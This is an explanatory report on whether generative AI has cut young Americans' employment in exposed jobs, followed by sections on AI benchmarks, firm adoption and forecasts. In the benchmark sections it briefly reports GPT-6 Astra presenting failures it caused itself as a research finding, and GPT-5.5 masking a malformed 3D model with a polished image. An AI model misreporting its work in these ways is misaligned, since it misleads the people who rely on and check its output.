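Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is 11 percent below its November 2022 level. That is about 19 percent lower than if it had grown by 10 percent, as it did in the other occupations (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Workers aged 35 to 49 have no such gap, and their employment in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10 percent.

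The 19 percent shortfall measures employment in exposed occupations relative to other occupations, so it is not the share of young people's jobs that AI has destroyed. Employment in the exposed occupations fell by 11 percent. The rest of the shortfall comes from growth in other occupations, some of which may have hired people who would otherwise have worked in exposed ones. Suppose 100 young people have jobs, 57 of them in exposed occupations (the actual share in November 2022) and 43 in others. If five people who would have become analysts become waiters instead, exposed employment falls by 9 percent and other employment rises by 12 percent. The shortfall is then 18 percent, even though all 100 people are still working.

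Something similar may have happened nationwide. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, report that 72.3 percent of Americans aged 22 to 25 had a job in the first ten months of 2022, and 72.0 percent had one between July 2025 and September 2026. The shortfall is therefore better evidence about which jobs young people can get than about how many are out of work.

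The shortfall has grown from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent. Earlier versions of the payroll study reported declines of 13 and then 16 percent, but those figures were adjusted for each firm's overall hiring, so they aren't comparable with the 19 percent.

### Fewer hires or more departures

When an employer leaves posts empty, its youngest age group shrinks first. Suppose a firm has 400 workers aged 22 to 25, with 100 of each age, and hires 100 people aged 22 each year as another 100 turn 26. If it starts hiring only 90 a year, it will have 360 workers in that group after four years, a fall of 10 percent, while the number of 40-year-olds will be unaffected. Nearly everyone who was 22 to 25 in June 2026 was between 18 and 22 when ChatGPT came out, so most of the missing workers probably never held the jobs in question.

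The payroll records support this account. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted workers as hired if they were on a firm's payroll but hadn't been a month earlier, and as separated if they had dropped off it, whether they quit or lost the job. Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 at all ages. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed quintile as in the least exposed, so extra departures can't explain the gap. Hiring rates for the two groups, however, diverged after 2022.

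Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic found a weaker version of the same result in the government's household survey, which interviews people in successive months. Each month, about 2 percent of people aged 22 to 25 start a job in an occupation with no observed exposure, and that rate has been stable. The monthly rate for the most exposed occupations has fallen by about half a percentage point. Its average since ChatGPT's release was 14 percent lower than in 2022. The drop is barely statistically significant, and it doesn't appear among workers over 25. Young people who weren't hired into these jobs may have stayed with their old employers, found other work or gone back to school.

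The Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) also found a drop in hiring, using government records that link workers to employers. It compared industries within each state rather than occupations. In the most exposed fifth of industries, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Their employment stayed stable in less exposed industries. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it was calculated from a smaller number of young workers. A firm that hires 20 people a year when it has 100 young workers, and 16 when it has 80, has a hiring rate of 20 percent both times, although it hires four fewer people.

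Meng and Chen, who studied the same type of records up to the end of 2025, found that the split between hiring and separations depends on how researchers treat very short jobs. If a shop hires ten people in a quarter and loses four of them and four existing staff before the quarter ends, it has ten hires and eight separations. A researcher who ignores jobs that start and end within the quarter would count six hires and four separations, with the same net gain of two workers.

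When Meng and Chen left out these short jobs, hiring accounted for about three-fifths of young workers' relative losses in exposed industries. When they included the short jobs, separations accounted for about four-fifths, although the estimates are imprecise. Both results describe the same change in employment. The count without short jobs, which points mainly to hiring, is more useful for someone seeking a first job that lasts.

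Layoffs may still matter in some places. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from the California unemployment claims project that college-educated workers in California in jobs exposed to AI have been laid off at higher rates.

A general hiring slowdown could also produce the age pattern, even if AI had no effect. Rodgers and Kassens, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describe the American labour market as "low-hire, low-fire". Many exposed jobs require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later, while cooks and cleaners often start at 18. When employers hire less, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds therefore falls faster in graduate jobs than in jobs like cooking and cleaning. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, and a noisier one among people aged 18 to 21. A general slowdown is probably part of the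 explanation, but it doesn't account for those results.

### Automation, experience and pay

If AI is causing the shortfall, the shortfall should be larger where people use AI to automate work than where they use it to complement their own work. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. They measured automating use, complementary use and total use in each occupation, and estimated how each measure was related to employment while holding the other two constant.

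For 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more automating use of AI (roughly the difference between an average occupation and a fairly high one). The gap was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for the oldest workers. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but for workers aged 41 to 49, employment growth was about 2 points higher in occupations with more of it. More recent usage data gave similar results.

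This is the strongest evidence in the study that AI itself is involved, because higher interest rates or worse schooling wouldn't obviously hit automated occupations harder than assisted ones. But it depends on the conversations of one company's customers. Meng and Chen made a similar comparison in the household survey and found a difference in the same direction, but it was too imprecise to confirm the result.

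Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the youngest workers fare worst because most of what they know is codified knowledge, which language models are also good at because they learn from text. Codified knowledge, such as the rules for depreciating a machine in a company's accounts, can be written down and taught. New graduates have little tacit knowledge, which comes from practice, such as an accountant's sense that a client's stock figures are too good to be true.

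To test the idea, the researchers had an OpenAI model score 7,514 job titles for codified and tacit knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is still limited. The result for young people loses statistical significance when the researchers account for the share of college graduates in each occupation. The scoring instructions also listed law, mathematics and programming as codified, so the codified-knowledge score may largely identify jobs that people enter with a degree.

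There is little sign so far that lower demand for young workers has reduced their pay. Base salaries have followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations, and the starting pay of young hires is not obviously related to exposure. Among people who stayed at the same firm, real pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. The records leave out bonuses and shares, which are largest in highly paid exposed jobs, so they could miss some pay cuts. Employers may also be slow to lower salaries and hire fewer people instead.

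### Interest rates

Critics, including Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet in the Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*, suggest that the rise in interest rates, which may also have started the wider decline in white-collar jobs, could explain the shortfall.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues responded with published estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation reacts to interest rates. Building work reacts strongly, because people borrow to buy houses, but it has little exposure to AI. Occupations more exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Young people's employment in the most exposed quintile had fallen by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed before adjusting for interest-rate sensitivity, and by 17.8 points after.

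This test is weaker than it looks because the sensitivity estimates come from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries. They may miss how higher rates cut off funding for software start-ups in 2022. They also don't distinguish young workers from older ones. However, excluding technology firms or computer occupations, where a shortage of start-up funding should matter most, leaves the gap much the same.

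Tucker estimated how industries react to unexpected changes in monetary policy. These changes could account for up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline through mid-2025, but they don't explain the rapid fall in hiring in the most exposed industries. Meng and Chen's measure of interest-rate sensitivity performed too poorly to confirm or rule out this explanation.

The timing does not fully fit either AI or higher interest rates as an explanation. Tucker found that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few employers could have been using it much. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen acknowledged that, after adjusting for changes affecting each firm as a whole, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. They concluded that other factors were at least partly responsible for the earlier losses. But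 the shortfall kept growing through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Higher rates are therefore a reasonable explanation for some of the initial decline but a poor one for most of the later decline.

### The pandemic and earlier recessions

Young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI was already shifting before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. When the pandemic closed restaurants and shops, office workers could work from home, so by mid-2020 young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Their relative employment then began to fall. LinkedIn profiles show that people who graduated from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and that this gap opened before ChatGPT's release.

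The end of that boom probably does not explain the later decline, because exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their 2018–19 position by November 2022. Their relative employment fell by about 30 points from its 2020 peak to mid-2026. The first 13 points reversed the boom, and the other 17 took employment below its pre-boom level.

This reply is convincing about the boom, but other slow changes could have started at the same time. Remote work spread during the pandemic, which also disrupted the education of the students who have since been looking for their first jobs.

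Exposed jobs for young people have also contracted in recessions unrelated to language models. Meng and Chen applied the same classification of exposed industries to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths, using 21 states with records for all three periods. The last row of the table shows how much the ratio of exposed to other employment fell for young workers relative to older ones.

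| Change in employment | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Relative change for young workers in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

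The relative decline is almost the same in all three periods, so its size is little help in judging whether AI caused it. The recent decline is unusual in two ways. First, it happened without a recession, and gaps anywhere near 16 percent were rare outside recessions between 2004 and 2019. Second, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs in both earlier periods but held steady this time, although their small gain could be due to chance.

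Even so, the recent gap may reflect differences between broad sectors more than AI exposure. Meng and Chen randomly reassigned the "exposed" label among industries in the same sector, and about 12 percent of the reassignments produced a gap at least as large as the real one. Exposed industries cluster in a few sectors, such as finance and professional services, so anything else that slowed those sectors' hiring of young people would look much like an effect of AI.

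### Education and remote work

Accounting for education weakens the payroll result more than any other adjustment. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the decline in the most exposed quintile shrank from 18 points to 9. In the larger sample of firms, which goes back only to 2021, the decline shrank from 19 points to 6 and was no longer statistically significant.

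Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, in which case the unadjusted figure includes harm that AI didn't cause. Or AI may hurt graduates because it can do what college teaches, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The data can't show which explanation is right, because no occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35 percent of workers with degrees, which leaves no highly educated, unexposed jobs for comparison.

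Problems specific to graduates can't explain all of the fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, and a gap also appeared among workers up to age 30. In occupations where most workers have degrees, however, young people's employment fell at every level of exposure, and exposure made much less difference. For graduate jobs, 6 to 9 points is therefore a more cautious estimate than 18.

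Studies disagree about whether AI or remote work better explains lower junior hiring. Employers may avoid hiring beginners for remote jobs because it's harder to train someone they rarely see. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler examined online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that the link between AI exposure and lower junior hiring largely disappears once they account for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to payroll data, the link with AI became stronger and the link with remote work shrank. One possible reason is that Lambert and Schindler identified juniors by role, while the payroll study used age, so a 40-year-old trainee would count as junior only in the first study. Any remaining disagreement seems to come from the data, and nobody has yet explained it.

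### How far the payroll result applies nationally

ADP's payroll sample contains few firms with fewer than ten workers and a higher share of exposed occupations than the country as a whole. It includes only firms that ADP served throughout the period, so it leaves out firms that closed or opened during that time. Employment in the sample grew by 6.3 percent from November 2022 to June 2026, about twice the national rate. Young people could also have moved to small firms outside the sample, although the results look similar when the researchers let firms enter and leave the sample.

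The American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, shows a much smaller gap than the payroll data. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed quintile fell by 2 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and the margin of error includes zero. The comparable payroll figure was 13 points.

The two sources agree about office work. In professional services, information and finance, the gap was 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll data. They disagree most about education, health and public administration, where the most exposed jobs did 7 points worse in the payroll data but 25 points better in the survey. That sector makes up 24 percent of employment in the survey and 16 percent in the payroll sample. Recent changes to the survey's population weights explain part of the difference, because the survey's national gap widens from 2 to 5 points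 when respondents are counted without weights.

Thus, 19 percent is probably too high for the whole country, but it is more credible for the private office employers that make up much of ADP's business. But the survey comparison stops in 2024, and most other sources show a larger gap later. In the monthly household survey, Meng and Chen found almost no relative decline for young workers in exposed occupations up to June 2025, but a decline of about 12 percent from July 2025 to September 2026. The earlier result is weak evidence against an effect, because the survey could reliably detect only a decline of about 11 percent or more.

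The later result is also fragile. The number of young people in exposed occupations didn't fall. The gap came from growth among everyone else, and it shrank to an insignificant 2 percent when each combination of occupation, state and month counted equally. That method gives a tiny occupation in Wyoming as much weight as all the software developers in California, so it measures something different, but a robust result would ideally hold under both methods.

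The payroll study's estimates have also become less stable. Comparing young workers within the same firm removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole firm, such as the loss of a major client. In August 2025, this method gave a decline of about 11 percent in the most exposed quintile. With the newest data and the same rules about which firms to include, the decline is about 5 percent and could be due to chance. Looser rules give about 7 percent, which is statistically significant. Under both sets of rules, the second most exposed quintile had a larger decline, of 11 to 12 percent. If exposure to AI were the main cause, the most exposed group should have done worst.

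### Graduates by what they studied

Counts of workers by occupation leave out people who tried to enter an occupation and failed. To include them, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, measured exposure by college major instead. They averaged the AI exposure of the occupations that each major's recent graduates had entered before ChatGPT. If 60 percent of a major's graduates used to become programmers, with an exposure of 0.8, and 40 percent became teachers, with an exposure of 0.3, the major would score 0.6. A new graduate keeps her major's score whatever job she takes, and even if she has no job.

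Among new graduates of the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 percent, according to the Census Bureau's September 2026 release of *Graduating into Disruption*. Moves to lower-paying sectors account for part of the fall in earnings. Gioino (2026) reports in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022* that many of these graduates now work in shops and restaurants. Earnings fell by far more than the drop in employment would suggest, as in the earlier example of the analysts who became waiters.

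Graduating into a large recession has typically cut first-year earnings by about 10 percent. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) compares the job market for graduates in computer science and related fields to such a recession. The comparison describes how bad the market is for these graduates, but it doesn't establish the cause. Computer science graduates also faced cutbacks in hiring as the technology industry pulled back from its pandemic expansion.

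Fairlie and Wu found no such damage in household survey data on unemployment. They studied people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree was a bachelor's and who had left education. They compared summer 2026 with the four previous summers because this group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year. They also calculated a rate that included "sidelined" graduates, who want a job but aren't actively looking and so aren't counted in the official rate. Including them raised the rate by nearly two points, but Fairlie and Wu found no significant increase in either rate in 2026.

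The two studies can both be right. A computer science graduate who works in a shop doesn't add to the unemployment rate but does lower the average earnings of computer science graduates. Also, if the most exposed majors produce a fifth of all graduates and their employment rate falls by 5 points, the rate for all graduates falls by only 1 point, which is hard to detect in a household survey with a limited number of recent graduates. Fairlie and Wu's result does make a sudden, widespread collapse in graduate employment unlikely, at least up to August 2026.

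Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, according to SIEPR, a Stanford University policy institute. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that AI is probably not driving the rise, because unemployment has also risen among young workers without degrees, whose jobs are less exposed to AI. Smith's (2026) analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, concludes that AI has reduced demand for some positions.

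A rise in unemployment among both graduates and people without degrees suggests a common cause, such as the general slowdown in hiring. But the two groups also compete for jobs. If graduates who can't find office jobs take work in shops, some people without degrees won't get those jobs, and unemployment will rise in the group that is supposed to show what happens without AI. Comparing the two groups would then understate AI's effect.

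Evidence from university syllabuses seems to contradict the findings on majors. Since ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more AI-exposed material have found their first jobs faster and started on higher pay. But these outcomes are measured only for graduates who found a job, so they are compatible with fewer graduates finding work. Courses also differ within a major, and employers may want the computer science graduates who have learned to work with language models.

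### Firms that use AI

All these comparisons rely on exposure scores rather than data on which employers use AI. If AI reduces junior hiring directly, the drop should be larger at firms that have adopted it.

Using résumés and job advertisements from the United States, Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found slower junior hiring at firms that adopted AI. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no decline for early-career workers that was specific to AI adoption. Meng and Chen discuss both studies and also cite research by Baird and colleagues, which found that adopting Microsoft's Copilot was associated with more entry-level hiring of software engineers.

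Differences in measurement are less likely to explain this disagreement, because all three studies examine the effects of actual AI use. Firms that adopt AI early may differ from the rest in ways that affect hiring. For example, a technology company that hired too many juniors in 2021 might both adopt AI early and cut junior hiring in 2023, which would exaggerate the estimated effect of AI. Comparing firms could also hide a real effect if junior hiring falls at firms without AI too, because they lose customers to firms that use it or expect to adopt it the next year. Some of the disagreement may also come from differences between Denmark and the United States in their labour markets and in how employers use AI.

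The payroll records don't identify firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could only compare states. Young people's employment in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19 percent in the states with the most Claude use relative to the size of their workforce, and the decline was smallest in the states with the least use. This is consistent with AI adoption reducing employment, but states with heavy Claude use also tend to have large technology industries, which had other reasons to stop hiring.

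Evidence from elsewhere in Europe is mixed. In Britain, Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London found in 2025 that firms with more exposed workforces had reduced employment, mainly in junior positions. His study compares firms by their exposure to AI rather than their use of it, a weakness it shares with most of the American work. In France, Palladino and colleagues studied permanent contracts and found that employers hired fewer young workers in highly exposed jobs, but also that fewer young workers left those jobs, much as in the American payroll data.

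Lodefalk and colleagues, who studied Swedish employers, don't treat a fall in employment among young workers as proof that technology has replaced them, because Swedish employment rules give employers reasons to protect long-serving staff. The youngest workers can therefore bear most of a reduction in staff, whatever caused it. Most American employers face no such law, but many still find it easier to leave a trainee post empty than to dismiss someone with fifteen years' service.

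## How fast AI could take over work: capability and adoption

An employer that stops hiring can shrink its workforce only as fast as people leave. If AI takes over the work faster than that, the employer has to dismiss people or keep paying staff it doesn't need.

How fast AI takes over work depends on how quickly it becomes able to do the work reliably and cheaply enough to be worth using, and on how quickly firms then adopt it and reorganise so that the hours it saves turn into extra output or fewer jobs. At the end of 2026, AI's abilities are growing very fast and about a quarter of American firms use it, but few firms have reported any change in how many people they employ.

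### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of them it timed skilled professionals it paid to do the work. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs, and the 50 percent horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it, since agents that succeed usually finish several times faster than people.

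A simple version of the curve is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 percent horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 16 hours and k is 1. The agent then succeeds 80 percent of the time on four-hour tasks, but reaches 99 percent only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would take many more short tasks, so the ten minutes only illustrates how quickly the usable length shrinks when an employer needs reliability.

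For years the 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's revised 2026 figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. In April, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated slower growth in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), with the horizon doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, or growing roughly six- to eightfold a year.

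The measure now has too few long tasks to assess the most capable models reliably. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reported no later update as of October. The leading models at the end of 2026 therefore have no reliable time-horizon estimate, though their horizons for this kind of work are probably longer than 16 hours.

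METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate jobs with eight-hour days. Its timings are for people new to the project, such as new hires, and someone who knows the project would be quicker. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, and agents do substantially worse when METR grades their work as a whole.

### Tests on ordinary work

OpenAI's GDPval covers more kinds of work. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks from their own jobs, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compare the AI's version with a human's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. OpenAI announced a score of about 71 percent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The company did not give a score for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and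 99.9%...* (2026).

The same GPT-5.2 completed only 2.5 percent of projects on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which tests whole freelance commissions. The index consists of 240 projects that professionals had done for clients on the website Upwork, including animations, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average cost was $633. Three reviewers compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. Almost half of the early failures were poor work, and over a third were incomplete.

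The best score when the index launched was 2.5 percent. Less than a year later, in July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 15.8 percent of projects, Opus 4.8 completed 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3 percent, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale Labs. Some of the increase comes from better test conditions, because the newer models had bigger budgets, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise their drafts. Employers could provide the same conditions, so the higher figures are more realistic.

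Neither test resembles an average office job. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of visual work, which language models do poorly, but leaves out anything that involves talking to clients, which may be even harder for them. The models' success rate on these projects didn't fall as the time a person would need rose. They could finish some work in minutes that takes a person hours, yet failed at jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music. Longer time horizons in software therefore don't show when AI will be able to do the rest of the economy's work.

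Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. The requirements they missed often called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of the six met the standard for employees.

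The hardest of these tests is GDPx, which contains 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. When the research firm SemiAnalysis launched the test in November, the best model scored 12 percent (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, *GDPx*, 2026). Because the tasks were chosen for their difficulty, the low score is weak evidence of how well AI can do routine office work, but it leaves room to measure further progress.

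In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He adds that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many.

### Reliability and cost

The need to check AI's work limits how much an employer saves by using it. Suppose a report takes an employee an hour to write. AI drafts it for almost nothing, checking the draft takes 20 minutes, and a bad draft means writing the report from scratch. If 80 percent of drafts are good, the employee spends an average of 32 minutes per report. If 99 percent are good, the average falls to just under 21 minutes, nearly all of it spent checking. To save much more time, the employer would have to trust the AI enough to stop checking its drafts.

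This makes the effect on jobs less gradual than the improvement in the models. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff have partly handed that step over to the model. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with other tasks as models become reliable enough at each one.

AI can't yet do much of the checking itself. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it to match human verdicts on older AI models. It then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers passed 6.3 percent. In one of those projects, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture was supposed to show a 3D model, but that model was malformed, which a reviewer could see only by opening it.

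Computing costs also affect adoption. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If it spent $100 on average and clients accepted 15.8 percent of the results, each accepted project would cost about $630, roughly what the average project cost when a person did it. That excludes the cost of paying someone to sort the good work from the bad. At a success rate of 50 percent, each accepted project would cost $200. The price of a given level of ability also tends to fall, but firms often want the newest model. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks.

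### The forecasts of November 2026

On 10 November the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than work without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. In August, even the group member who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

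Their main reason was an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for around 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI. Even in their most aggressive August model, the chance of reaching that level by November was less than 4 percent. The speed-up matters so much to them because better AI can speed up the research that produces better AI.

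They then extended the trend in several ways. Extrapolating the models' research judgment in a straight line gives the second half of 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work is automated point to late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI speeds them up point to mid-2028. Their own model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

These dates are close together but not independent, because most rely on METR's estimate or on evidence from Anthropic and its staff. METR's range is also wide, and a speed-up near the bottom of it would have been much less surprising. The group published in a hurry and says there may be modelling errors, though it doubts they would change the conclusion. In August, however, it erred by expecting too little progress. By then it had also stopped relying mainly on time horizons because, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead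 (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, nobody knows what horizon, if any, would let a company do without programmers.

AI research may be one of the easier kinds of office work to automate, because much of it happens on computers and experiments often give a measurable result. The forecast is more doubtful where it extends from AI research to all white-collar work. Even if it is right about when AI could do that work, a law firm could take years longer to change how it works.

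### How many firms and workers use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two. In September 2023, 3.7 percent had used it to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10 percent had, according to Tabarrok (2026) in *AI and Employment*. The bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, which lifted the figure at once. Only the later results are comparable with each other, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists them:

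| Two weeks ending | US firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | 17.3% |
| 3 May 2026 | 19.5% |
| 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |

The last figure was collected after the survey's wording changed again. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that an executive order made the bureau replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its questions starting 19 October. The share dipped slightly in the first survey with the new term and recovered in the next.

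Adoption has sped up. It rose by about 2 percentage points between November and May, then by 5 points between May and October. Half of firms would use AI by late 2029 at the average rate for the whole period, or about a year earlier at the May-to-October rate. Over shorter periods, firms' plans have predicted adoption well. At the start of 2025, around 9 percent planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption in June matched the plan.

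The share of firms that use AI understates the share of workers employed at those firms, because large employers are more likely to use it. In surveys up to early October, an average of 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1 percent of those with five to nine. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that in the winter of 2025–26, the 18 percent of firms that used AI employed 32 percent of workers.

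Workers report more use than firms do, probably because many use chatbots without telling anyone. In the Real-Time Population Survey, run by Alexander Bick and colleagues, about 37 percent of American workers said in August 2025 that they used generative AI for their job. They used it for about 6 percent of all working hours. Those figures are more than a year old and likely too low now.

Most of this use was still shallow in early 2026. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Of their firms, 69 percent used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. That winter, 95.7 percent of American firms surveyed by the Census Bureau said AI had not changed their total employment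 in the previous six months.

AI use per user seems to be growing faster than the number of users. OpenAI says that the average active business user sent its most advanced models 3.5 times as many requests a week in November 2026 as in April, according to Newsroom America. Requests are a rough measure of use, since one agent working alone can generate hundreds of them.

### Electricity, computers and the internet

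Earlier technologies took decades to change how people worked. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and that they took about two more decades to reach half. Many early users replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work. That usually required a new building, and few owners wanted to build one while the old one was still usable.

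Computers spread faster. About a quarter of American workers used one at work in 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer, and about half did by 1997. Bick and colleagues found that about 20 percent of adults used personal computers three years after they reached the mass market, compared with 30 percent for the internet and 55 percent for generative AI at the same stage.

Those who expect AI to follow the old pattern say that the slow part is reorganizing work around a technology, not buying it. A company that adds a chatbot to an unchanged process is much like the factory with one big motor. It still has to decide who answers for mistakes and what its staff should do with the time they save. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, adds that AI's abilities are uneven. He says that no American occupation has all of its tasks handled by Claude and that complex work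 still needs people to direct it and catch errors (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly argued that AI is moving faster than any earlier general-purpose technology. There are good reasons why it might. Office workers already have computers and internet connections, so employers don't have to wait for old buildings to wear out before adopting it. A new model can reach every customer on the day of its release, whereas factories bought motors one at a time. AI can also do some of the reorganising, for example by writing the software that connects it to an old database.

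The history therefore sets no minimum time for AI adoption. Firms mostly don't need to replace equipment to use AI, so a forty-year wait like the one for electric motors is very unlikely. Liability and the need to rearrange people's work still cause delays, and the Census figures fit a change that takes several years. But those figures mostly describe firms adopting tools that need supervision, so they may be a poor guide to how fast firms would adopt AI that doesn't.

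### How pace decides who loses a job

Take an occupation of 1,000 people in which 10 percent leave each year to retire, change career or care for a relative. If every employer stops hiring, 900 remain after one year and 810 after two. The occupation has shrunk by 19 percent and nobody has been dismissed. In general, the share remaining after t years is

(1 − a)^t

where a is the share who leave each year. Halving the occupation this way would take about six and a half years. A faster cut requires layoffs, and the table shows how many if employers wait until the end of the period to make them.

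| Jobs cut, out of 1,000 | Layoffs if cut over five years | Over two years | Over one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 400 | 0 | 210 | 300 |
| 500 | 90 | 310 | 400 |

A cut of 400 jobs could therefore mean no layoffs if it happens slowly, or 300 if it happens fast. A slow cut hurts people who are never hired, most of them young, while a fast one also hurts experienced staff who have mortgages and whose skills fit one occupation. A fast cut also leaves less time for extra demand to save jobs.

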